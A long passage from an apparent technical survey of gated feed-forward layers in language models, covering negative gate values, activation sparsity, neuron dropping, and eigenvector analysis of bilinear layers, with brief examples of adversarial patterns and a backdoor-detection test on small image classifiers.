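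It is harder to say why removing the negative values from a trained model makes it worse. They may do something useful, or the rest of the model may have adapted to them and needed more than a few hundred million tokens to readjust. Models trained from scratch provide better evidence, and they suggest that negative values help modestly. Small models without negative gate values needed 8.70 billion tokens to reach the loss that ordinary ones reached after 5.71 billion. But in Shazeer's comparison, ReGLU, whose closed gates output exactly zero, was only 0.009 behind SwiGLU, which is about the size of the variation between runs, so a model can evidently learn to do without negative gate values.

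### How far the leak account goes

The leak explains the opposition between layers better than propose-and-reject does, at least in models with clear opposition, but the case is less clear in models with weak opposition. In Mistral-7B, for example, the next layer writes 0.162 along the previous contribution and damps it by 0.201, leaving −0.039. A random direction gets about 10% less damping, which is enough to halve the remainder. Dam and Gopalakrishnan had decided in advance what would refute the claim that the opposition is mostly unspecific, and the weakly opposed models met that criterion. They attribute this to the arithmetic, which is reasonable, but their main percentages therefore apply to six models and not to gated models in general.

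The figures also exclude each layer's average contribution and the five residual-stream coordinates that are large at every token. Patrawala and colleagues' measurements include both. When they are included here, the share for random directions holds in five of the six models, and the share for the previous layer's usual directions holds in four.

Other results do show some selectivity. In three models, directions that promote a token unsuited to the context were damped 1.04 to 1.14 times as much as directions that promote a suitable one. Restoring what a layer had erased also did 1.3 to 3.5 times as much harm as adding an equally large piece of another text's contribution. This could be because the erased content was wrong, or only because later layers are adapted to its absence.

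Damping does not require a leak either. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have no gates and damp contributions through active neurons whose output opposes their input. In a public pair of 1.3-billion-parameter models, the ReGLU model, which has no negative gate values, came closer to opposition between layers than the SwiGLU model, although neither reached it. Models trained without the leak may learn another way to damp the stream.

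### What "no match" means

It helps to write the layer's output as two sums, one for each state of the gate:

FF(x) = Σ_open SiLU(gᵢ·x)(uᵢ·x)dᵢ − Σ_closed |SiLU(gᵢ·x)|(uᵢ·x)dᵢ

The first sum is the memory lookup. The second sum is zero in ReLU and ReGLU layers, including those in models converted to ReLU for speed. In other layers, the second sum is closer to an ordinary linear layer, because most of its variation comes from uᵢ·x when the gates are only mildly closed. This sum shrinks the residual stream where the value vectors resemble the up vectors.

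With "no match", the neuron therefore outputs almost nothing only if the gate is far below zero or u·x is near zero. If the gate is only slightly below zero, the neuron returns a little of the value with the sign reversed. This might be useful in the neuron that responds to "Massachusetts". If the gate doesn't detect the place but the up vector detects a slight trace of it, the neuron would remove some of that trace. This seems doubtful as a general explanation, because layers remove helpful and harmful parts at the same rate. It could still be true of particular neurons, and Kong and colleagues' results are a reason to check the unusual ones individually.

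The second sum also complicates experiments that switch neurons off. Setting one typical neuron to zero removes its retrieved value where the gate is open and a negligible amount elsewhere. Setting thousands to zero also removes much of the damping, at every token, so later layers receive larger contributions than they did in training. Some of the resulting damage would be unrelated to what those neurons store. A researcher could separate this damage from the effect of losing the stored values by switching the neurons off only where their gates are open.

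## How many neurons are active at once?

The key-value reading is much more useful if only a few neurons matter for each token. When a memory returns three entries per query, a researcher can explain the output by looking up the three matching keys and reading their values. Nobody can explain a sum over thousands of entries this way, even if each entry has a clear meaning. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, so it computes 458,752 coefficients for every token.

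In gated models, the reported share of neurons active at once ranges from nearly all to fewer than one in five. Much of this spread comes from differences in how researchers define "inactive".

### Three definitions of sparsity

Activation sparsity is the share of neurons that count as inactive at a given token. A neuron can count as inactive if its coefficient is exactly zero, if its coefficient is below some threshold, or if the layer or the model works about as well without it.

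To see how far apart these can be, take an invented layer with ten neurons and these coefficients at one token:

4, −3, 0.5, 0.3, −0.3, 0.2, −0.2, 0.1, 0, 0

Suppose that the ten value vectors all have length one and are at right angles to each other.

| What counts as active | Active neurons | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient other than zero | 8 | 20% |
| Coefficient of at least 0.25 in size | 5 | 50% |
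| Smallest set that keeps the output within 15% | 2 | 80% |

Counting exact zeros requires no threshold, but it is nearly useless for SwiGLU, where a coefficient is zero only if g·x or u·x is zero. Counting coefficients above a threshold is also unreliable, because scaling u down and d up by the same factor can push a coefficient below the threshold without changing the neuron's output.

The last row depends on the value vectors as well as the coefficients. With only the first two neurons, the output is off by 14% of its length. If the six small contributions all pointed in the same direction, they would add up to 1.6, and leaving them out would cause a 30% error. Many neurons with small coefficients can therefore have a significant combined effect on the output, even if each has a negligible effect.

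Most studies measure the model's loss or test scores instead of the layer's output, and large errors in that output can leave both almost unchanged. *Prox* finds that SwiGLU coefficients roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. If the fit were exact, the largest 30% of coefficients would account for 88% of the sum of squares. With value vectors like those in the example, dropping the rest would change the output by about 35% of its length. Yet, as mentioned earlier, most of the tested models barely got worse when only 30% of coefficients were kept.

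(In a SwiGLU layer, a closed gate doesn't automatically make a neuron inactive under any of these definitions.)

### Exact zeros

Research on this question started with ReLU models, in which most coefficients were zero at any given token even though nothing in training explicitly required it. Li and colleagues (2022) called this the "lazy neuron phenomenon". A later system, Deja Vu, used small trained networks to predict which neurons would be needed and skipped the rest. According to *MOYU* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2024), it made OPT models two to six times faster at 75% sparsity.

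Recent models with squared ReLU are even sparser. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 92.7% of the coefficients in NVIDIA's Nemotron-H-8B are exactly zero, and that this share barely varies between batches of text. The paper also tracked a 162-million-parameter model during training. Its share of zeros started at about 50%, as expected if random weights give negative dot products half the time, and quickly rose to 82%.

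The cleanest comparison with SwiGLU comes from Ge (2026), *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (not the MemGLU study by Ge, Yang and Nie). Ge trained models whose experts contain both SwiGLU and squared-ReLU neurons. In the largest model, with 1.03 billion parameters, each expert has 288 of the former and 432 of the latter. The two groups have the same number of weights, and the expert adds their outputs.

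On held-out text, 85.7% of the squared-ReLU coefficients were exactly zero, compared with about one in 85 million of the SwiGLU coefficients. In an average expert, about 62 squared-ReLU neurons and practically all 288 SwiGLU neurons were therefore nonzero. Both groups had the same inputs and training text, so the difference comes from the design of the neuron.

Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect less sparsity from SwiGLU than from ReLU. They argue that training tends to shrink positive activations, and that it shrinks them more with ReLU. But their proof assumes that a SwiGLU coefficient is always smaller than the corresponding ReLU activation, which is false when u·x is large. For example, if both projections are 3, the SwiGLU coefficient is 8.6, while the ReLU activation is 3. The shape of SiLU is enough to explain SwiGLU's lack of exact zeros, even without their argument.

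Exact zeros don't necessarily make a model worse. In Ge's 152-million-parameter models, experts made only of squared-ReLU neurons reached a perplexity of 18.97, compared with 19.40 for SwiGLU experts, averaged over three seeds. The models were small and trained on only about a billion tokens, so this may not hold at larger scales.

### Converting gated models to ReLU

Developers have tried to get exact zeros in existing SwiGLU models by replacing the activation function. Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced SiLU with ReLU and continued training, and a later method, ProSparse, added a penalty that pushes more coefficients to zero. Ma and colleagues report that ProSparse reached about 80% sparsity with a 1% increase in perplexity.

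*Stochastic activations* (2025) reports a less successful attempt, in which fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter, Llama-like model with ReLU made 80% of the activations zero but left the model uncompetitive.

The same paper also found that, in a model trained with ReLU, many of the weight vectors feeding the ReLU had shrunk to less than a thousandth of the average length. A neuron with such a vector has practically no key. If 80% of activations are zero, this could mean that every neuron is inactive on 80% of tokens, or that 80% of the neurons are never active and the rest are always active. Only the first case resembles a memory with selective keys, so a study of sparsity should also report how often each neuron is active.

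Interpretability findings about a converted model's memories may not apply to the original, because conversion changes the weights and removes the contributions from closed gates.

### How many SwiGLU neurons can a model do without?

Another approach keeps the activation function and drops small activations. *ReLU² Wins* (Zhang et al., 2024) did this with models that don't use ReLU and, according to Ma and colleagues, reached nearly 70% sparsity with minimal loss. CATS, from the same year, sets a threshold on the activated gate. TEAL sets thresholds on the inputs to each weight matrix, so it also drops coordinates of x. Neither CATS nor TEAL retrains the model.

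Ge tested how much a SwiGLU model loses in this way, using a second 1.03-billion-parameter model whose experts each contain 576 SwiGLU neurons and no squared-ReLU neurons. For every token and expert, Ge kept only the coefficients with the largest absolute values. The loss is in nats, the unit of log-perplexity.

| Neurons dropped | Neurons left per expert | Increase in loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
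| None | 576 | 0 | 13.97 |
| 20% | 461 | 0.0001 | 13.97 |
| 40% | 346 | 0.0013 | 13.99 |
| 50% | 288 | 0.0036 | 14.02 |
| 70% | 173 | 0.0247 | 14.32 |
| 80% | 115 | 0.0687 | 14.96 |

Dropping half of the neurons barely raises perplexity, while dropping 80% raises it by 7%. In this model, however, the router excludes the most neurons. Each expert layer has 39,744 neurons across 69 experts, and each token passes through only four experts, which have 2,304 neurons in total. Dropping half of those leaves 1,152, and dropping 80% leaves 460. That is about 1% of the layer, but still a lot of neurons to read for one token in one layer.

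Szatkowski and colleagues made the broadest comparison across gated models, testing 13 pretrained models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. At each token, they kept just enough of the largest coefficients for their absolute values to add up to a chosen fraction of the total. In the invented layer above, a fraction of 80% keeps two neurons and 90% keeps four. They applied the same fraction to every layer and looked for the highest sparsity at which a model kept at least 99% of its average score on nine tests.

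The results ranged from 44% to 74%. The last column of the table shows what these percentages mean in numbers of neurons.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Share dropped | Neurons left per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 6,912 | 50% | about 3,400 |
| Gemma3-27B | 21,504 | 74% | about 5,600 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8,192 | 44% | about 4,600 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14,336 | 52% | about 6,900 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4,864 | 47% | about 2,600 |
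| Qwen2.5-32B | 27,648 | 66% | about 9,500 |

Larger models tend to be sparser in percentage terms, and Szatkowski and colleagues expect this to continue as models grow. But larger models also have wider layers, and the larger model in each of these pairs needs more neurons per token. The percentage is the right measure for making models faster, but the number of neurons matters more for reading a layer entry by entry, so the larger models are harder to read this way.

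Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised the droppable share in Gemma3-27B from 74% to 84%, the highest of all, but lowered it in Qwen2.5-3B from 71% to 60%. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their numbers as lower bounds because a rule adjusted to each layer might drop more.

### Does the gate choose which neurons matter?

Tests that rank neurons by only one of the two projections also give indirect evidence about which vector is the key. If g alone selected the memories, the neurons with the largest gate outputs should be the ones the model needs.

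In ordinary pretrained models, they often aren't. Yin and Li ranked the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B by the size of either the gate output or the up projection, dropped some of them, and measured the model's average accuracy on eight tests. The unedited model scores 67.7. For the last row, they first trained the model on 30 billion tokens with 85% of its neurons switched off at each token, using the same ranking.

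| Neurons dropped | Ranked by gate | Ranked by up projection |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67.6 | 67.8 |
| 50% | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| 75% | 51.0 | 57.8 |
| 85% | 42.0 | 50.3 |
| 85%, after training | 65.0 | 63.9 |

*Prox* supports the result for unedited models. It compared CATS, which ranks neurons by the gate, with COUNTDOWN, which ranks them by the up projection, in ten models with 60%, 75% or 90% of the neurons dropped. Ranking by the up projection gave the better average task score in all 30 comparisons.

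Neither the gate nor the up projection alone ranks neurons nearly as well as the full coefficient. Dropping 75% of Qwen3-8B's neurons raised its perplexity from 8.2 to 15.1 when they were ranked by the gate, and to 12.7 when they were ranked by the up projection. *Prox* ranks neurons by a low-compute estimate of the full coefficient, and dropping 70% that way raised perplexity only to 8.4. This favours treating g and u as a pair, at least for deciding how much a neuron writes.

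The up projection's advantage may come from how the two rankings treat neurons with closed gates. Closed gates have small outputs, so ranking by gate output would remove nearly all closed neurons at high sparsity, along with the damping they provide. Ranking by u·x keeps the closed neurons with large up projections, which contribute the most among closed neurons. One could test this by dropping only neurons with open gates and checking whether ranking by u·x still works better.

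After training, the gate overtakes the up projection, as it did in the Llama-3.2-3B runs described earlier. The gate also came out ahead in Qwen3.5-4B (64.7 against 63.4), while the two nearly tied in Llama-3.2-1B. Yin and Li suggest that when the up vector is the selector, u·x must both rank the neurons and set the size of what they write, whereas a gate vector can specialise in ranking.

So a model can learn to use its gate vectors as keys in a fairly strict sense, but ordinary pretraining doesn't seem to produce this. The trained Llama-3.1-8B runs on about 2,150 neurons per layer and loses 2.7 points of accuracy. This shows how few neurons a model can learn to run on, but the original model may have been using far more.

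### Does droppable mean uninformative?

The loss of 0.0036 nats in Ge's sweep is an average over more than five million tokens, so it does not establish that half of the neurons have no bearing on a given token. The same average could come from a negligible loss on every token, or from a loss of 3.6 nats on one token in a thousand and none on the rest. A loss of 3.6 nats divides the probability of the correct token by about 37. If the affected tokens were rare names and dates, the average would hide the kind of retrieval that the key-value reading is meant to explain.

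The sweep gives only averages, which can hide differences between rare and common tokens. In the same paper's 1.03-billion-parameter models, mixing in squared-ReLU neurons reduced the loss by 0.015 nats on the rarest quarter of tokens but by only 0.003 on the most common quarter. A useful follow-up would drop the small coefficients and then list the tokens whose probability fell the most.

Measures of damage also disagree with each other. With 60% of Qwen3-8B's neurons dropped, ranking by the gate gave a slightly lower perplexity than ranking by the up projection (9.1 against 9.8) but a much lower task score (59.6 against 73.6). The disagreement was more extreme when *Prox* dropped about 70% of Gemma-3-12B's neurons at one setting. The average task score barely changed, from 77.9 to 77.5, but perplexity rose from 7.4 to 946, so whether the model seems to need those neurons depends on the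 measure.

The number of neurons needed varies by task too, and a neuron that is unnecessary for one task may be necessary for another. Szatkowski and colleagues also tested LLaDA-8B, which has the same architecture as Llama 3 but generates text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. It could lose 83% of its neurons on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, but only 51% on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to.

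The number of active neurons also varies between tokens. When *Prox* applied a fixed threshold within a layer, one token in ten kept at least 36% of the neurons and another one in ten kept at most 19%. Letting the number vary gave better task scores than keeping the same number for every token, by 1.8 points on average in two Qwen3 models. There may therefore be no single number of memories that a layer retrieves.

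A neuron can also carry information and still be droppable because another neuron duplicates it, like the near-identical extreme neurons in Llama 2 7B.

A large coefficient also does not guarantee that a neuron is informative. Guo and colleagues point out that some neurons in gated layers have much larger activations overall than others. A neuron that writes almost the same vector at every token may be essential to the model without revealing anything about the particular text. Ma and colleagues plotted activations for a sentence and for a list of random words, and saw that neurons active at one token tended to remain active at later ones. The effect looked stronger for the random words, so they doubt that it reflects meaning. They show only four plots and no measurements, but their observation is a reason to subtract each neuron's average coefficient before counting a large value as a match.

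Far fewer neurons matter for individual tasks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* finds that about 100 neurons across the whole model are enough to control its behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites similar evidence for arithmetic, where small sets of neurons detect, for example, the range an operand falls in.

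These counts are compatible with thousands of active neurons per layer because they include only neurons that affect a particular comparison. For example, a test of subject-verb agreement can compare the scores of "is" and "are" after a given subject. Neurons that raise or lower both scores equally don't affect the result, however large their coefficients are. A reader might therefore be able to explain why the model preferred "are" by reading the relevant entries one by one, but would still have to go through thousands to explain everything a layer wrote at that token.

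## What can be read from the weights of a bilinear layer?

Reading a layer one neuron at a time is impractical if thousands of neurons write something at every token. With a bilinear layer, a researcher can instead pick one direction in the output, such as the direction that raises the score of "swim", and use the weights, without any text or recorded activations, to calculate which inputs make the layer write in that direction.

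This works because each output of a bilinear layer is a sum of products of pairs of input coordinates, with fixed weights. A SwiGLU layer also multiplies each neuron's product by sigmoid(g·x), which depends on the input, so no fixed set of pair weights describes what it computes.

### One matrix per output direction

Write r for the chosen output direction. A neuron's contribution along r is its coefficient times r·dᵢ, so the whole layer's output along r is

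r·FF(x) = Σᵢ (r·dᵢ)(gᵢ·x)(uᵢ·x)

Writing each product in its matrix form from earlier, xᵀ(gᵢuᵢᵀ)x, and adding up the symmetric parts gives a single matrix

Q = ½ Σᵢ (r·dᵢ)(gᵢuᵢᵀ + uᵢgᵢᵀ)

and the output along r is xᵀQx, which mathematicians call a quadratic form. The neurons have disappeared from this expression.

Every coordinate of the output has its own Q. Together these matrices form a third-order tensor, a three-dimensional table that describes the layer completely. For a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, the table would have 69 billion entries, about 500 times the number of weights in a layer of the usual size, so in practice one computes Q only for the directions of interest.

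Because Q is symmetric, its eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … are at right angles to each other, and its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are ordinary real numbers. With eigenvectors of length one, the output along r becomes

xᵀQx = Σⱼ λⱼ (vⱼ·x)²

Each term depends on a single direction of the input. If most eigenvalues are close to zero, a few terms make up nearly all of the sum. Bias terms can be included by adding a coordinate to x that always equals 1.

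### Two neurons in two dimensions

Take a layer with these two neurons:

| | g | u | d | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (4, 4) | x₁x₂ |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, −3) | x₁² |

The first coordinate of the output is 4x₁x₂ + 3x₁². Its matrix Q has the rows (3, 2) and (2, 0). The eigenvalues are 4 and −1, and the eigenvectors point along (2, 1) and (1, −2). After scaling these to length one,

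4x₁x₂ + 3x₁² = 4·(2x₁ + x₂)²/5 − (x₁ − 2x₂)²/5

For the input (2, 1), the neurons' coefficients are 2 and 4, so the first output coordinate is 4·2 + 3·4 = 20. The eigenvectors give 4·5 − 0 = 20. The input (−2, −1) also gives 20.

The second output coordinate is 4x₁x₂ − 3x₁². Its eigenvalues are −4 and 1, and its eigenvectors point along (2, −1) and (1, 2). The same two neurons produce a different pair of eigenvectors for each output coordinate, and none of these four eigenvectors points along either neuron's g or u.

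One neuron would have been enough for the first coordinate alone, because 4x₁x₂ + 3x₁² = x₁(3x₁ + 4x₂), which is what a neuron with g = (1, 0) and u = (3, 4) computes. *CP-MLPs* (Arefin, Heidari and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, the smallest number of bilinear neurons that can produce a given Q is the number of its positive eigenvalues or of its negative ones, whichever is larger. Each neuron can supply one eigenvalue of each sign, as the difference-of-squares formula for a single neuron suggests. If each neuron had to use the same vector for g and u, the layer would need one neuron for every nonzero eigenvalue.

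So what the layer computes along r determines Q but not a unique set of neurons. The same holds for the whole layer. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised tensors are equal.

### What becomes of the key

In this reading, the key is an eigenvector associated with an output direction rather than with a hidden neuron. The match is the squared projection (v·x)², and λ sets how much the layer writes along r for a given match. An eigenvector therefore behaves like an artificial neuron with g = u = v.

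The match is the same for v and −v, so each eigenvector key represents both a pattern and its opposite. Combining eigenvectors cannot separate the two, because a bilinear layer without biases gives exactly the same output for x and −x.

One can rewrite the entire layer as a memory of this kind by choosing output directions r₁, r₂, … of length one and at right angles to each other:

FF(x) = Σₖ Σⱼ λₖⱼ (vₖⱼ·x)² rₖ

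For a residual stream of 512 dimensions, that gives up to 262,144 keys, whereas a typical layer of that size has about 2,000 neurons. The rewriting is useful only if nearly all of the eigenvalues are negligible and people can interpret the remaining eigenvectors, and neither condition follows from the algebra.

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed the tensor view before anyone had tested it on trained models. He treats the input as a weighted sum of features, which makes a bilinear layer's output a sum over pairs of features. A researcher can therefore study each pair separately, whereas in a ReLU layer the effect of one feature can depend on all the others together. Sharkey hoped that a manageable set of pairwise interactions would explain a far larger number of features.

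### Handwritten digits

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, trained small models with one bilinear layer and 300 dimensions to classify handwritten digits. For each digit, they took the output weights as r, computed Q and displayed the eigenvectors as images. Many looked like the digit or one of its strokes. Keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The top eigenvectors of models trained from different starting weights had cosine similarities of around 0.9.

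An eigenvector can still be misleading on its own. The strongest positive eigenvector for the digit 1 responded most to images of 4s. The strongest negative one detected horizontal lines in the middle of the image, so it probably cancelled that response. Another eigenvector for 1 had strokes with different slants in its positive and negative parts, which is possible because the sign of the match doesn't matter.

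The clear pictures also depend on how the researchers trained the models. Without added noise, the eigenvectors had large values near the image border, where pixels are rarely lit. Adding noise between layers during training removed these artefacts and raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. This is arguably a point in the method's favour, since the eigenvectors showed overfitting that could not be seen from the accuracy figure alone.

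The follow-up paper, *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, includes a test with a known answer, adapted from a public challenge. A classifier had to output "true" for images that resemble one particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. In the bilinear version, Q had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector was a picture of the target. A squared projection suits this task because an image and its negative project onto the target with opposite signs, which squaring removes. Earlier solvers needed the training data and several separate insights, but they worked on the challenge's original network, to which the eigenvector method doesn't apply.

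### Attacks built from the weights

If the eigenvectors control the classifier, a researcher should be able to use them to make it misclassify images. The same paper uses them to construct patterns that make the model classify images as a chosen digit, without training or trial runs.

Adding an eigenvector to an image works poorly, because eigenvectors for different digits overlap and adding one would activate several at once. The researchers instead took ten eigenvectors and calculated the pattern whose dot product is 1 with the chosen eigenvector and 0 with the other nine. The pattern for a 3 doesn't look like a 3. Adding these patterns to test images lowered accuracy much more than adding the same patterns with their pixels shuffled, and the model misclassified more of the images as the chosen digit.

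In a model trained without noise, the attack still worked when the pattern was limited to border pixels that are lit in fewer than 1% of images. This is better evidence than the pictures because it shows that the directions affect the model's decisions. It also shows that the input that best picks out a key can look quite different from the key.

### Small language models

Pearce and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written children's stories. They subtracted the average direction of nine other verbs from the output direction for "swim", because without this step the eigenvectors reflected grammar that applies to any verb. After the subtraction, one positive eigenvector responded to aquatic animals as subjects. A negative one responded to water in contexts without swimming, such as rain and baths.

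The strongest negative eigenvector lowered the output for "swim" after words related to swimming, and the researchers saw the same pattern for other output words. They suggest that these negative eigenvectors cancel crude predictions already in the residual stream, so that the layer can replace them with better ones. The top positive eigenvector mixed two contexts, "love to" and putting on clothes (as in "swimsuit"). These observations come from a preliminary study of a very small model.

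The follow-up study examined a six-layer model with 33 million parameters and described in detail one circuit that the researchers say they cherry-picked. The output direction came from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features. The chosen feature is active on words like "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. Q had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66.

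It uses the same difference of two squares as the single neuron, spread over a whole layer. Let s be the strength of the features that predict negative words and n the strength of the negation features. In simplified form, the output is (s + n)² − (s − n)². When s = 1 and n = 0, this is 1 − 1 = 0, and when both are 1, it is 4 − 0 = 4, so the layer writes the feature only when both kinds of features are present.

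To see how typical this is, the researchers approximated many autoencoder features using only their top eigenvectors, in this model and in two others trained on web text, with 162 and 335 million parameters. On tokens where the feature was active, one eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's true activation, and two gave more than 0.75 for most features. A correlation of 0.75 still leaves 44% of the variance unexplained, so two keys capture a feature's behaviour only roughly.

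The result also depends on the autoencoder. In one experiment, training it 16 times longer raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error barely improved. In these deeper models, computing the eigenvectors from r uses only weights, but finding a meaningful r required data, because an autoencoder learns its features from recorded activations.

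### Several layers at once

The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) counts interpretability among the least developed uses of tensors and finds only three substantive works on it. Depth is a central difficulty. For digits, Pearce and colleagues handled two layers by treating each eigenvector of the second layer as an output direction of the first and repeating the calculation. But the number of eigenvectors multiplies with every layer, so with 300 dimensions, two layers give 90,000 eigenvectors per digit and three give 27 million.

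In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) avoid this growth by finding the directions between layers that matter most to the network as a whole. In a three-layer classifier of house numbers from street photographs, they removed about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. By their measure, the network effectively used between 2 and 13 dimensions at each point between layers, compared with the 83 to 229 estimated by examining each layer in isolation.

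The paper's table shows that its bilinear networks were slightly less accurate than ordinary networks, although the paper describes their accuracy as equal. The three-layer model scored 85.4%, compared with 87.3% for a ReLU network, and the gap was between 1.5 and 2.2 points at every depth. The first two layers were mostly linear, with about 90% of their interaction weights (by norm) involving the constant input. It is therefore unclear how well the method would work on a network whose early layers are less linear.

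Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the tensor to compare models. They use the weights to calculate a cosine similarity between the functions that two networks compute. They tested this measure with a backdoor, training a house-number classifier to answer "9" whenever an image had a small black diamond in the corner. The attack worked 96% of the time and could not be detected from accuracy on clean images.

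They then scored how clearly several measures separated training checkpoints from before the attack from those after it. Comparing outputs on clean images scored 0.09, the tensor measure scored 0.24, and the part of the tensor for the digit 9 scored 0.43. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond scored highest, at 0.62, but this requires already knowing the trigger. The tensor measure needs an earlier checkpoint for comparison, so it can detect that a model has changed but can't reveal the trigger in a single suspicious model.

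### Half of a SwiGLU neuron is bilinear

The networks in these experiments are bilinear, while most released language models use SwiGLU. As shown earlier, a SwiGLU neuron's coefficient is exactly

½(g·x)(u·x) + ½(g·x)tanh(g·x/2)(u·x)

The first term is half a bilinear neuron with the same weights. The second is odd in x, meaning it changes sign when x becomes −x.

All the eigenvector methods apply to the first term, but how useful they are depends on the size of the second term. Since u·x multiplies both terms, their ratio depends only on the gate pre-activation, so the table omits u·x.

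| g·x | SiLU(g·x) | Bilinear half | Remainder | Size of remainder relative to bilinear half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.14 | −1.50 | 1.36 | 0.91 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −0.50 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| −0.2 | −0.09 | −0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 2.86 | 1.50 | 1.36 | 0.91 |

The ratio of the remainder to the bilinear half is |tanh(g·x/2)|. It reaches one half when |g·x| is about 1.1, exceeds 0.9 from about 2.9, and approaches 1 as |g·x| grows. For a single neuron, the remainder is therefore nearly as large as the bilinear half whenever g·x is far from zero. If the gate is open (g·x is large and positive), the two add, and the bilinear half gives only about half the true coefficient. If the gate is closed (g·x is large and negative), they nearly cancel, and the bilinear half gives a large coefficient where the neuron writes almost nothing.

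The approximation is good only when g·x is close to zero, and neurons in that range usually contribute little to the output. In the larger SwiGLU model of Ge and colleagues, gate pre-activations above 0.88 accounted for over half of the sum of squared coefficients. At 0.88, the part that the approximation omits is already 41% as large as the bilinear term.

Suppose that g·x is normally distributed with mean zero and independent of u·x. If g·x has a standard deviation of 1, the bilinear half accounts for 70% of the neuron's average squared output and the remainder for 30%. With a standard deviation of 3, the split is 53% to 47%. These figures are only a guide, because real gates are closed more often than open.

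In a whole layer, the remainder can be larger than the bilinear part. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* points out that reversing a gate vector leaves the remainder unchanged. If two neurons have the same u and d but opposite gate vectors, their bilinear halves cancel and their remainders add up to (g·x)tanh(g·x/2)(u·x)d. At g·x = 3, the pair outputs 2.7(u·x)d, which Q does not capture at all.

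The comparison is easy to make in a real model by running the layer on x and on −x. As noted earlier, half the sum of the outputs is the bilinear part, so half the difference is the remainder. The ratio of their lengths over ordinary text would show how much of the layer the eigenvectors could explain.

### Approximating the rest

Arefin and colleagues note that expanding SiLU as a power series turns the coefficient into a sum of terms of degree 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The degree-2 term is the bilinear half, so describing the remainder this way would take infinitely many further tensors. The series also stops converging once g·x is larger than π in absolute value, so it fails for wide-open gates.

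For any fixed set of open gates, a ReGLU layer is exactly bilinear, and one can compute Q from the open neurons alone. But the set changes from token to token, so each token needs its own Q, and computing it requires running the model.

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives the quadratic function that best fits a given layer, assuming normally distributed inputs with a known mean and spread. The formulas cover both gated and ungated layers. In the paper's experiments, a quadratic fit explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs of a small ReLU digit-recognition network.

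A gated neuron is harder to fit. In the idealised case with a standard deviation of 1, adding a linear term to the bilinear half raises the explained share from 70% to about 82%, the most any quadratic can reach. Language-model activations also don't follow a bell curve exactly, so the digit result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a layer of Llama.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) instead trains a separate bilinear network on a language model's activations. The researchers can then analyse that network from its weights. This method works for any language model, but it describes the structure of the activations, not how a SwiGLU layer computes them.

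### Training with or without the remainder

If bilinear models performed as well as SwiGLU models, developers could train them instead. The differences are small so far. On TinyStories, *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* reports a loss of 1.337 for a bilinear model and 1.321 for SwiGLU after the same number of passes through the data. With equal training time, the gap narrows to 1.337 for bilinear and 1.336 for SwiGLU, because the bilinear layer runs slightly faster.

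In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) found the two layers "basically the same" in language models with about 500 million parameters. Models that also used a bilinear version of the attention layers needed about 4% more training data to reach the same loss. These models are far smaller than current commercial ones, and Riggs took the settings from a code base tuned for a different design.

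A trained model with SiLU gates can also be converted to a bilinear one. SiLU is the β = 1 case of Swish, t·sigmoid(βt). At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, which leaves only the bilinear part, t/2. Lowering β from 1 to 0 removes exactly the remainder, and further training lets the other weights adapt.

Pearce and colleagues did this with TinyLlama-1.1B, a SwiGLU model already trained on 3 trillion tokens. The table gives the loss on held-out web text.

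| Version | Further training (tokens) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 2.559 |
| SwiGLU kept | 105 million | 2.294 |
| Bilinear | 105 million | 2.450 |
| Bilinear | 500 million | 2.354 |

The original does worst only because its developers had trained it on a different mix of text. The fair comparison is with the SwiGLU model that had the same further training. The bilinear model's loss is 0.156 higher than that model's, which makes its perplexity about 17% higher. After 500 million tokens, the gap to that same SwiGLU model is 0.06. In the follow-up study, both versions trained on 400 million tokens. The bilinear one ended with a loss about 0.05 higher, or roughly 5% higher perplexity, and the gap was still shrinking.

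This is a small drawback for a model that one can analyse with eigenvectors, but the conversion doesn't make the original analysable. Pearce and colleagues warn that it may change the model's knowledge and circuits in unpredictable ways, and they recommend using the bilinear version itself. To draw conclusions about the original, one would first have to show that the two versions work alike inside. Similar losses are not enough to show this, since two models can predict text equally well by different means.

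## Are gated neurons as interpretable as learned dictionaries?

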